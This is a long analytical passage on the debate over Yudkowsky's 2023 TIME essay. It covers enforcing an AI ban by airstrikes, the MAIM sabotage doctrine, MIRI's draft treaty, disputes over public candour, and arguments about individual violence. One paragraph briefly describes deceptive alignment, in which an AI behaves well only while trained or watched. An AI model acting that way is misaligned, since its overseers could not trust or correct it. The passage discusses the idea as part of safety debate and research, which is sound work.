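Mathers was right that most international agreements, including those on nuclear proliferation, bind only their signatories. Yudkowsky did not dispute this the next day, and more or less conceded it by calling an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". Eth was describing what powerful states might do, not what a treaty entitles them to do. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or when the Security Council authorises it. A coalition that included all five permanent members could therefore make its strikes lawful, but the non-signatory in Yudkowsky's example is Russia, which has a veto.

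Devin Kalish, who was mostly comfortable with the proposal, considered legitimacy its weakest point. Within a country, people usually know who has the authority to make and enforce laws. Yudkowsky had not specified how many states, or what share of the world's population, the alliance would need to include before it could threaten everyone else. Kalish asked whether a treaty among NATO members would entitle them to threaten China, and whether the enlarged group could threaten Russia if China then joined. Without a rule for this, it is hard to say how the alliance differs from a mafia that sends threatening letters to AI developers.

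Kalish was less troubled by the nuclear risk itself, because NATO already accepts one. Article 5 of its treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Losing one country to an invader would be less bad than global nuclear war, but members accept the risk of nuclear war because a credible promise protects them all. That promise applies to attacks, though, and a country that builds a data center has not invaded anyone. Kalish acknowledged that existing arrangements either risk nuclear war over an invasion or punish states for developing forbidden weapons, and that in practice almost none do both.

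### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Yudkowsky cited one precedent, the June 1981 raid in which Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A forum commenter, JWS, added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected secret reactor in Syria. JWS, who did not claim to be an expert, noted that both raids led to sabre-rattling and proxy conflict rather than open war.

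The two raids show that a state can bomb a single site to stop a dangerous technology without starting a general war, but they are poor models for enforcing a treaty. Iraq and Syria had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, so in each case a non-member attacked a member. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a violation of the UN Charter, which makes it unlawful force under the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn a day earlier. Historians disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret programme.

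Jason replied more simply that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. He added that no one was suggesting bombing Russia, though Vladimir Putin's army had been in Ukraine for a year. JWS had already accepted that "all bets are off" with nuclear-armed states. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but JWS thought it could answer a conventional strike by disrupting trade, launching mass cyberattacks or invading Taiwan, or could drop the promise once under attack.

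The objection matters because the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons. Vice wrote that it was hard to imagine a restrained American response to an airstrike on a data center in San Antonio, noting that the United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory.

Another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley otherwise. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent, since giving in to one ultimatum invites another, and expected the Americans to speed up their research and hide their data centers. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because a coalition that has already accepted the ban is more persuasive than a lone rival making demands. Still, it suggests that his plan would work only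 if the United States and China both joined before anyone made threats.

### Working out the gamble

Bensinger argued in the thread that even a 15 percent risk of extinction should make people drastically more scared of AGI than of nuclear war. A commenter called justsaying then asked him how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove, but nobody replied with figures.

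The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose that AI will cause extinction with probability *p* if governments do nothing. A ban backed by airstrikes halves that risk, but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the ban saves an expected share *p*/2 of humanity and costs an expected share of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. It breaks even when

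*p*/2 = 0.05, so *p* = 10%.

With eight billion people alive, the expected gain and loss are then 400 million lives each. At Will MacAskill's estimate of 3 percent, the ban saves 120 million lives on average, while the expected loss remains 400 million. At 95 percent, in line with Yudkowsky's "over 90", it saves an average of 3.8 billion lives, with the same expected loss.

This assumes that the ban works. If it works only with probability *s*, and the extra danger of war exists either way, the break-even point rises to 10%/*s*. The table gives the expected net lives saved, in millions.

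| Extinction risk without the ban | Ban certain to work | 50% chance of working | 25% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −280 | −340 | −370 |
| 10% | 0 | −200 | −300 |
| 20% | +400 | 0 | −200 |
| 50% | +1,600 | +600 | +100 |
| 95% | +3,400 | +1,500 | +550 |

If the ban has less than a 10 percent chance of working, no value of *p* can justify it. So even someone certain of doom needs some reason to think the ban would work.

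The added risk of war matters just as much. If the United States and China had both joined and only small states stayed out, one extra percentage point might be a better guess than ten, and the break-even point for a ban that was certain to work would fall to 1 percent. If China stayed out, ten points might be far too few. In the thread, the commenter RobertM thought Yudkowsky's proposals could plausibly be about right at an extinction risk of 10 to 20 percent, while another commenter, titotal, found this highly unlikely at 10 percent. Either could be right depending on which countries refuse to sign, which helps explain their disagreement.

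The example so far leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever living. Suppose that their lives are together worth *F* times those of the present population, and that civilization fails to recover from the nuclear war with probability *c*, in which case their lives are lost as well. If the ban is certain to work, it breaks even when

(*p*/2)(1 + *F*) = 0.10(0.5 + *cF*).

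If recovery is certain and the future is worth 99 times the present, the break-even point drops from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. If civilization has a 10 percent chance of never recovering, the break-even point cannot fall below 2 percent, however large the future is. If that chance is 50 percent, the break-even point stays at 10 percent, and if it is higher, counting future people weakens the case for the ban.

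Anyone who cares a great deal about future people, and expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war, can therefore justify enormous risks to the living by pointing to an extinction risk of a fraction of a percent. This style of reasoning worried Mathers. He argued that people who know their estimate is far from most experts' should be wary of taking extreme action because of it, since otherwise extreme actions will happen even when most experts expect them to do harm. He thought it much less objectionable to recommend such actions to governments, which will also hear from experts with more typical estimates.

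### Enforcement in 2025

Two years later, the idea of attacking data centers had supporters much closer to government and industry. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and cyberattacks, and could escalate to physical strikes on data centers. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could expect to gain dominance by racing to build superintelligence.

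A LessWrong reader remarked that, at a high enough level of abstraction, this was not too different from Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence. The main thing the reader found lacking in Yudkowsky's version was an escalation ladder, a known sequence of steps from mild to severe. A deeper difference is that Yudkowsky wanted allies to enforce a ban they had accepted themselves, and told them to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from such a conflict. Their scheme needs no treaty and lets countries keep competing in AI as long as none makes a bid for dominance.

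*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this kind of deterrence as promising but points out several weaknesses. Deterrence carries a threat of military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than halt it for good. It could also become less stable as computer security improves. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

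*The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025) quotes the essay's airstrike sentence as an example of the belief that a treaty would need extremely strong enforcement, and argues that a treaty probably would not need it. The paper describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which every state does best if all hold back, and each races only because it fears the others will. Once political leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough". This argument applies to governments that are rational and convinced of the danger, whereas Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes for the case of a government that was not convinced.

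He and Soares kept this point in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that some countries might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger, so a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement. The supplement also includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would deny non-members the AI chips that members could use under supervision. Its notes cite India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but the book's central argument is that it would not survive the creation of even one superintelligence.

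The airstrikes come under *Article XII* of the supplement, "Protective Actions", which cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow a member with credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence, or is about to begin, to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force.

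The draft treats such attacks as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members do not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

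| | Yudkowsky's essay (2023) | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who strikes | Allied countries that have joined the ban | Any rival great power | Any member of the treaty |
| Whom they strike | A country outside the agreement | A state bidding for dominance through AI | Members, non-members and states that have withdrawn |
| What triggers it | Building a GPU cluster | An attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence |
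| Steps before an airstrike | None in the essay; advance warning in the addendum | Spying and cyberattacks | Sanctions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council |
| Review afterwards | None | None | By the executive council |

The case for force also differs. Yudkowsky argued from the near-certainty that everyone would die. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. This lets them appeal to many more people, but it also means that the risks of using force must be much lower for it to be justified. Yudkowsky left "GPU cluster" undefined, while they propose that no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

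They are as explicit about force as Yudkowsky was, although comparable agreements often leave military action implicit. Their reason is similar to his. They think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and that spelling out the rules also helps prevent abuse.

None of this fully answers Mathers. Article 51 covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. The draft describes non-members as acting "in violation of" articles they never accepted. Members promise not to treat a proper strike as an act of aggression, but that promise does not bind a non-member that is struck. The review may also be weak. If the council decides by consensus, as it does on inspections and amendments, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable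 its AI chips, and can still become a target afterwards.

Aaron Scher and colleagues cite precedents more recent than Osirak. One is Stuxnet, the cyberweapon with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Others are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, first by Israel and then by the United States. Scher qualifies such comparisons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that governments have done similar things "to some extent" but that his treaty is not a normal proposal.

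Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so Jason's 2023 objection applies to these cases too. Article XII has no counterpart to Yudkowsky's second sentence and does not mention nuclear retaliation. MIRI's team relies instead on the United States and China together having enough influence to bring nearly every other state into the treaty. If they do, the added risk of nuclear war could be small. But if a nuclear power such as Russia still refused to join, the members would have to decide whether to bomb it anyway, and only the 2023 essay answers that question.

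## The 2023 dispute over candour and credibility inside the safety community

Many people who accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning, including some who supported the treaty he proposed, wished he had not published his argument in TIME. Others thought someone should have done so years earlier. They argued on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and much of the disagreement was about the community's habit of discretion, which Yudkowsky had broken.

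### The earlier habit of discretion

Before 2023, most people who worried about extinction from AI discussed it with each other, with AI researchers and sometimes with officials, but seldom with the public. One LessWrong commenter, who approved of the essay, said that many people and organisations had explicitly decided not to explain the situation to laypeople. The commenter wrote that a 25-year-old software engineer in San Francisco could see what was coming, while a 65-year-old politician in Washington had no idea the debate existed. Nobody had exactly lied, in the commenter's view, but "the world was deceived". The commenter thought the pause letter continued the deception, because its drafters had chosen their words by political calculation.

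Another commenter thought this went too far and listed powerful people who had already heard of the risk. In 2016, Barack Obama discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, with WIRED, and a report from his administration cited papers by MIRI. Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors in 2017. Boris Johnson brought up existential risk in a speech in 2021. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held senior posts in Joe Biden's White House. The press had covered the subject on and off since at least 2014.

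The list disproves the claim that no world leader knew of the debate, but it also shows that some officials heard of the risk and set it aside. Obama's report, for example, said that general AI was at least decades away. The list's compiler also agreed that many people, including MIRI, had consciously tried to keep AI risk from becoming a prominent political issue. "Deceived" is too strong a word for silence about a risk that newspapers had covered for years. Still, a newspaper reader could easily have learned that Musk was worried but not that many researchers put the probability of extinction at several percent or more.

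A third commenter doubted that the silence had been calculated. The commenter argued that no big magazine or broadcaster would have run such a warning before ChatGPT, and that the pause letter was mild so that people as different as Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque would sign it. This is partly right. By 2023 the press had become so interested that TIME approached Yudkowsky for the essay, according to a LessWrong user who had spoken to one of the magazine's staff writers. But the press's earlier lack of interest cannot explain why organisations also chose not to try.

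Yudkowsky gave up discretion because he had concluded that researchers would not solve alignment in time. Keeping quiet made sense while they seemed to have a chance, since a public row could lose them goodwill at the AI companies. He later recalled that he had publicly declared in the early 2020s that the technical work would not be finished in time, and that MIRI had then mostly turned to warning the world.

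### The case against publishing

jacquesthibs, who started the Effective Altruism Forum thread, gave the basic objection on 30 March. The essay would not work, he wrote, so the safety community would lose credibility, and would find it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. He was less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading companies, and thought that speeding up alignment research might win more support than proposing long bans.

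A commenter called lilly disagreed that the essay would alienate people. The reaction on Twitter seemed fine to her, her friends and family had been growing more worried for months, and she thought TIME's readers would see the danger in a powerful technology that nobody understood. jacquesthibs answered with links to nineteen hostile tweets. lilly replied that such tweets were a minority when she searched for the article and sorted by date.

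About a day later he was more hopeful. He wrote that things had "blown up way more than I expected" and that he could begin to see a path to much more investment in alignment, partly because Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter. He added that events could go in any direction. The follow and the nineteen tweets were both very thin evidence, and his change of mind mainly shows how little anybody could tell in the first two days.

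His original argument also assumed too quickly that failure would lead to lost credibility. Both men thought governments would probably not adopt Yudkowsky's plan, but they disagreed about whether asking for it anyway would do harm. A failed demand can make its supporters look foolish, but it can also make a smaller demand look reasonable.

#### Making colleagues' work harder

The LessWrong user dxu, who had mixed feelings about the essay, was "vaguely annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams" and tentatively predicted that their jobs would get harder. Another user reported that the prevailing view inside one leading AI lab was that Yudkowsky had come across as an unhinged lunatic. If the report is accurate, safety researchers there had good reason to be annoyed, since they depend on the respect of colleagues who might now associate them with him.

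Another commenter wanted to delay the demand for a shutdown, arguing that few people took alignment seriously because nothing very frightening had happened yet. The commenter thought researchers should first show a misaligned AI killing people in a simulation, in a way that anyone could see might extend to all of humanity. Such a demonstration would count for less if the public had already decided that alignment researchers were crackpots. Someone replied that it might count for more, because everyone could see that Yudkowsky had written his warning beforehand and who had mocked it.

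Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics, gave the best answer in jacquesthibs's thread to the worry about colleagues. He described two strategies: speeding up alignment research while staying friendly with the big AI companies, and getting governments to slow AI down together, even if this angers people at those companies. Yudkowsky's essay helps the second strategy, and Tomasik thought that worrying the public and governments was the most plausible way to slow AI down. Developers would resent it, but if the alarm worked well enough, they would have to comply.

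Tomasik's distinction explains why sensible people could reach opposite conclusions about the essay. The harm fell mostly on researchers who needed the companies' goodwill, while any benefits went to people trying to reach governments. Someone who thought the labs' own safety teams were humanity's best hope would therefore tend to regret the essay.

#### The wrong public face

One LessWrong commenter wished that the essay had not appeared. The commenter called Yudkowsky "obnoxious, arrogant, and most importantly, disliked", and expected the public to take AI risk less seriously the more it associated the subject with him. The same commenter sympathised with his frustration and thought him massively underrated and a much better thinker than most people.

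Doubts about Yudkowsky's credibility long predated the essay. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, an earlier LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, described the many smart people he had met who he wished would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The student thought they saw him much as they would see someone who believes the September 11 attacks were an inside job, a person who enjoys having discovered an important secret that everyone else is too complacent to see.

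Another LessWrong user asked in 2023, "Who else is gonna write the article?" This is a good reply, because nobody else was putting the case so starkly to a mass audience, and TIME had asked Yudkowsky. The objection also depends on readers knowing and disliking him. Mathematicians and machine learning researchers often did, and his reputation was a handicap mainly with them. Most of TIME's readers had probably never heard of him, and when lilly showed the essay to one friend, the friend deferred to him as people defer to virologists on vaccines.

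#### An outlying view as the insiders' view

Critics objected to Yudkowsky calling his partner's email about her daughter "the insider conversation". A defender replied that the passage still brought the public closer to the truth. The defender argued that most people building AI, weighted by how much they contributed, probably thought extinction was a serious possibility, and that the public did not know this. The defender took "a serious possibility" to mean a chance above roughly 5 percent.

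In jacquesthibs's thread, the commenter Linch gave some support to both sides. Linch wrote that surveys of AI researchers who publish at prestigious conferences often found single-digit percentage estimates of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. People Linch talked to at OpenAI and DeepMind tended to say between 0.1 and 10 percent, and Linch could not recall meeting anyone working on AGI who put it above 50 percent.

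A reader of the essay could easily conclude that insiders expect everyone to die, whereas Linch described many insiders as thinking it could happen, which is alarming enough. This is the hardest objection for Yudkowsky's defenders to dismiss, because it concerns accuracy and they were praising him for telling the truth. Yudkowsky could have answered it by adding one sentence on the range of expert opinion, without softening his account of his own beliefs.

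#### Crying wolf

Tomasik worried that a few years without a disaster would make the next alarm harder to raise. Another participant in jacquesthibs's thread, titotal, expected that everyone else who warned about AI would also be called a Luddite or a fearmonger, especially if decades passed without an apocalypse.

RobertM replied to titotal that this was an empirical claim about public relations, that it was not obviously correct, and that it had little to do with whether Yudkowsky was right. RobertM saw it as part of a pattern of urging people to manage how others perceive them when they should be communicating what they believe.

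Soon after the essay appeared, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky whether it would be better to wait for GPT-6 if the public could be roused only once. Yudkowsky answered that nobody was calling the current systems dangerous. He said people now seemed able to see that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it go well, and he did not want to make the "galaxy-brained clever political move" of trying to time public support.

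That is a better reply to the charge of bad timing than to Tomasik. Yudkowsky gave no date for the disaster, so a year without one can't refute him, but readers may remember only that somebody said they were all going to die. After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Conversation among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor* was still worried that the movement could justifiably lose a lot of credibility if language models turned out not to lead to superintelligence, even though the real danger might arrive five or fifteen years later. The commenter wished that someone prominent would endorse the book's thesis while saying clearly that superintelligence might be a long way off, so that somebody would still be believed afterwards. But the commenter wasn't sure that credibility works like this, since it often doesn't seem to in other fields.

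### The case for publishing

Those who welcomed the essay thought ordinary people deserved to know about the debate over AI risk. The LessWrong commenter who had complained of deception acknowledged that many readers would disagree with Yudkowsky, some for good reasons and some for bad ones, but argued that people cannot judge the sides of a debate they do not know is happening.

An exchange in jacquesthibs's thread shows how strong the old habit still was. After lilly showed the essay to four friends, Wil Perkins strongly objected to sharing it with people who knew little about AI safety, because it might drastically change their opinion of effective altruism. lilly pointed out that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the essay never mentioned effective altruism. Larks disliked criticising people on public relations grounds when they were doing something useful and sharing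 true, widely available information.

The best reply to this argument is that writers should also tell readers how uncertain the danger is. A duty to warn people that they may die does not justify telling them that they will. Yudkowsky can answer that he was certain, or nearly so, and that pretending to have more doubt would have been dishonest. But he knew that most experts disagreed with him, and he could have told readers that too.

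Another commenter thought that telling people nearly all the truth "almost never works well in politics", and suspected that many people, including Yudkowsky and the commenter, were prone to living in the "should-universe". This is Yudkowsky's term for the mistake of acting as if the world were already as it should be.

#### When a gamble makes sense

The reply was that Yudkowsky had tried the more careful approach for a long time, had watched others try it, and had seen it fail. LessWrong users disagreed about what kind of change the essay represented. dxu called it an attempt to heave a gigantic rock through the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming absurd. dxu reasoned that if your model of the world predicts doom by default, you look for actions with very uncertain results, because the expected result is unacceptable. A user whom others addressed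 as Anna saw the essay as the simple and obvious strategy of telling people the truth about something they cared about, now that a lot of supposedly clever manoeuvring "has turned out stupid". A third user thought both descriptions were true.

dxu's reasoning can be made exact with invented numbers. Suppose that humanity survives with probability *s* if everyone stays discreet. A blunt public warning has a 10 percent chance of starting a movement that raises the odds of survival to 90 percent. Otherwise it backfires, and halves *s*. The chance of survival after the warning is then

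0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *s*/2 = 0.09 + 0.45*s*,

which is greater than *s* whenever *s* is below about 16 percent. Someone who gives humanity a 5 percent chance should publish, because the warning raises it to about 11 percent. Someone who gives humanity a 70 percent chance should keep quiet, because the same warning lowers it to about 40.

This may be why jacquesthibs mentioned that he was less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky when he objected to the essay. Two people can agree on how the public will react and still disagree about whether to publish. Leaving the choice to individuals is also a problem, because a single writer can take the gamble alone, the most pessimistic person in the field has the most reason to take it, and everyone else shares the consequences.

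One LessWrong commenter disagreed that the old approach had failed and thought the trend in alignment research was positive. The commenter at first claimed that researchers had solved deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only because it is being trained or watched, but withdrew the claim when others challenged it. Someone replied that even a positive trend may be too slow, because solving alignment might take 200 years while superintelligence might arrive in 14.

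#### A large demand and its real reason

Yudkowsky thought policymakers would accept such a large demand only if they knew the real reason for it. One LessWrong user liked the essay for spelling out how much was needed and for making its motive clearer than the pause letter had. Readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had suspected that the people behind the pause letter were losing the AI race and wanted to slow down the winners. That suspicion is natural when somebody cites a vague danger and asks for a six-month pause, but it is much harder to hold about Yudkowsky, who wanted every large computing cluster on Earth shut down because he thought his partner's daughter would die.

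The same user still planned to sign the pause letter and suggested a third kind of document, in which companies and governments would each promise to stop if a critical mass of others did. Nobody would have to stop alone, and everyone would learn how many others were willing.

Another commenter went further and argued that anyone who thinks a policy is the minimum that would work should refuse to moderate it, because nobody widens the Overton window much in under five years by arguing incrementally. In jacquesthibs's thread, NickLaing wrote that the essay showed intellectual integrity, since someone 99 percent sure of doom can hardly just suggest better alignment research.

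This is a good argument for stating the danger plainly, but less clearly one for spelling out how the ban would be enforced. One LessWrong user at first thought the airstrike sentence was unhelpful, because Yudkowsky could have written "make it illegal" and let readers imagine the rest. On reflection the user was less sure, since politicians who propose new laws often talk about long prison sentences, and voters may like them for it.

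#### No one could impose a single message

Much of the criticism assumed that the safety community had a shared message that Yudkowsky could spoil. ThomasW, writing in jacquesthibs's thread, thought this was out of date. So many people now worried about AI that they were unlikely to share a strategy, and discussion among them would not and should not produce "message discipline". One bad article might have hurt everybody when there were only a few major news stories about AI risk. By March 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Musk and Yuval Noah Harari were also talking about the risks, and a reader who thought Yudkowsky was a crank could still believe one of them.

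ThomasW's argument is a strong reply to titotal's fear that everybody would share the blame. It is a weaker defence of the essay itself, because speakers are responsible for what they say even if nobody can coordinate them. ThomasW accepted that the public might still treat everyone as one group, though he thought this was becoming less likely.

### Mowshowitz on which candour was worth its price

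Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, did not fit either camp. He shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns and believed that artificial superintelligence would by default probably wipe out humanity. But he was less certain than Yudkowsky, and more hopeful that systems capable of this would be hard to build and would not arrive soon.

Mowshowitz wrote that if Yudkowsky was right about the danger, his was "the only known sane proposal". Mowshowitz was less certain, but he still strongly supported working to slow or stop very large training runs, with global limits on their size. He was not sure he would put his own effort there, because he did not think this was humanity's only chance. He was more optimistic about a deal with China than most people he talked to, because he thought one would be in China's interest, and he expected that governments could probably enforce it without bombing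 anything. He thought many people should not support Yudkowsky's plan as written, because they did not share the beliefs behind it.

Even if Mowshowitz had fully agreed with Yudkowsky about the risk, he would have kept the essay's central demand, an international ban on sufficiently large training runs, but left out the two widely quoted sentences on airstrikes and nuclear exchange. He accepted that this would have made the essay less stark and explicit. He did not conclude that Yudkowsky, given his beliefs, had chosen wrongly. The essay had prompted a question at a White House briefing, and Mowshowitz thought it hard to know, especially in advance, which bold statements were drawing that attention and which were only adding risk.

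Leaving out the sentences might have helped less than he hoped. Any competent interviewer would have asked what should happen if a country refused to stop, and Yudkowsky would have had to give the same answer or avoid the question. But an answer in an interview includes its conditions and reaches fewer people than a sentence in TIME.

Mowshowitz was more critical of what happened after publication. People on Twitter asked Yudkowsky extreme hypothetical questions. Yudkowsky answered them, and joked that he would "immediately lose all my magic powers" if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. Mowshowitz compared Yudkowsky's position to that of a chatbot whose users keep trying new prompts until it produces something terrible. He thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise, and that others were right but unwise to post. He chose not to repeat the worst ones.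 In jacquesthibs's thread, Devin Kalish mentioned a "quite bad and now deleted tweet" in which Yudkowsky had argued that even nuclear war would be worth it to prevent AI.

Mowshowitz would not have answered many of the questions, since some people ask them only to collect damaging quotations. Yet he valued Yudkowsky's willingness to show his reasoning and apply it to whatever anyone asked, and thought the world would be better if more people did a little more of this. On his view, a person can refuse to lie about the danger and name the policy they want without having to answer every stranger's question about hypothetical wars. This was probably the most useful advice anyone drew from the episode, because Yudkowsky could have followed it without weakening his argument.

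According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent, and suggested rethinking what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz replied that if high intelligence implies hiding your true beliefs, Cowen should consider what a highly intelligent AI would do. Cowen's remark also does not account for how bluntness can make a writer more credible. Listeners discount people who seem to choose every word for effect, and a writer who visibly damages his own reputation is at least likely to mean what he says. Roon, a pseudonymous Twitter user who posts about AI, admired the essay's intellectual honesty and looked down on people who privately expected doom but would not say so.

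### The people being warned about

Some of the anger came from people who build AI. TeddyW, who said he was one of them, wrote in jacquesthibs's thread, "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be." He said Yudkowsky had accused developers of continuing their work while believing it was about to kill everyone. According to TeddyW, developers did not believe this and worked on AI because they thought it would do great good.

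Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, believed that TeddyW was honestly describing himself and many others. But Bensinger said he knew from experience that lots of people in machine learning thought AGI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. TeddyW said he had never met anyone so depraved, and suspected that people at MIRI had talked themselves into this belief in an echo chamber.

Linch, who had not met such people either, saw little moral difference between accepting a 5 percent and a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. Linch pointed out that oil company employees mostly don't dwell on climate change, and that many AI developers probably avoid thinking about the risk of AI in the same way, or assume that someone else would build AGI first. Linch didn't think it useful to call any of them low-lifes, and wanted them to be able to say openly that many people would consider their work evil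 and that they had their reasons for doing it.

In May 2023 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, asked his colleagues for more empathy, more unity between people with different concerns about AI, and less vilification of OpenAI. His request is compatible with a blunt warning. Yudkowsky could have told readers that they were in mortal danger and that most of the people creating the danger did not believe in it. That would have been more accurate and would have given somebody like TeddyW less reason to stop reading.

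### What each side was predicting

The claim that people are owed the truth is a moral one, so later events cannot refute it. One LessWrong commenter thought the essay might be worth it "for honesty reasons" even if it turned out to be bad strategy. Most of the other claims imply predictions, but the people who made them rarely stated those predictions in a form that anyone could check, so the table restates them in a checkable form.

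| Claim made in 2023 | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The demand will fail and cost credibility (jacquesthibs, 30 March) | Legislators ignore calls for a ban and avoid the people who made them | Legislators propose a ban, or consult its advocates more often |
| Other alignment teams' work will get harder (dxu) | Lab staff become less willing to support safety work or sign warnings | Support inside the labs holds steady or grows |
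| Yudkowsky is a poor public face | People who hear the warning from him worry less than those who hear it from others | The messenger makes little difference |
| A quiet few years will discredit the warning (Tomasik) | Public concern falls as models improve without a disaster | Concern holds steady or rises |
| Public alarm can force companies to slow down (Tomasik) | Governments impose limits that companies dislike but obey | Alarm grows and governments still impose nothing |
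| Credibility will vary from speaker to speaker (ThomasW) | People who distrust Yudkowsky still trust Hinton | Distrust of one spreads to the rest |
| A large demand needs its real reason | Plain talk of extinction wins more support for strict limits than milder reasons do | Milder reasons win as much support or more |

The prediction in the first row can now be partly checked. *AI Development Pause*, a LessWrong topic page, lists a September 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Three and a half years after the essay, a demand close to its central one had sponsors in both houses of Congress. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and the bill's existence does not show that Yudkowsky's essay helped. The pause letter came out on the same day as the essay,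 and AI improved enormously in the years that followed, so the two sponsors might have reached the same position even if TIME had never asked him to write.

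## Whether extinction warnings encourage violence by individuals

Yudkowsky's essay asked governments to use force, but some critics worried that individual readers might use it themselves. Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, raised this concern in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* within a week of the essay's publication. He told people who predicted an AI apocalypse, "Stop. You're going to get someone killed."

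Solana also doubted that they meant what they said. He compared them to people who call abortion murder, and said the only ones he had ever believed were those who planted bombs at clinics, because he would expect people to do the same to a factory down the block that was killing newborn babies. Yudkowsky, in his view, seemed to be responding to the end of the world mostly by going on podcasts. Solana did not expect him to attack anybody, but thought there were plenty of "crazy people" looking for a reason to.

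### Solana's dilemma

Solana's two claims are compatible, because a reader can believe a warning even if its author does not. But his test of sincerity implies that everyone who warns of extinction without hurting anybody is pretending, and if one of them did hurt somebody, he could count that as proof that the warnings are dangerous.

The test assumes that a person who truly expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence. That follows only if violence would prevent the deaths, and Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that it would not. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the lab he runs, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. If a researcher died, someone else would make a similar discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity,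 because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Yudkowsky compared such violence to parents killing puppies because their child has cancer, which would not cure the child no matter how certain they were of the diagnosis.

This argument undermines the comparison with abortion. Someone who thinks abortion is murder can believe that closing one clinic saves some lives even if the rest stay open, but on Yudkowsky's account, closing one AI lab saves no one if the rest stay open. He thought the fear of nuclear war after 1945 was a better comparison. People who expected every country to get the bomb worked for an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and did not attack the owners of uranium companies to prove that they were afraid.

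The puppy comparison is too simple, though, because, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, a person who attacks an AI executive probably thinks the executive is helping to cause the danger, whereas puppies have nothing to do with cancer. Yudkowsky would also value delay, since he thinks safety research needs decades, so he has to show that an attack would harm the campaign for a ban more than the little time gained would help. He argues that movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail.

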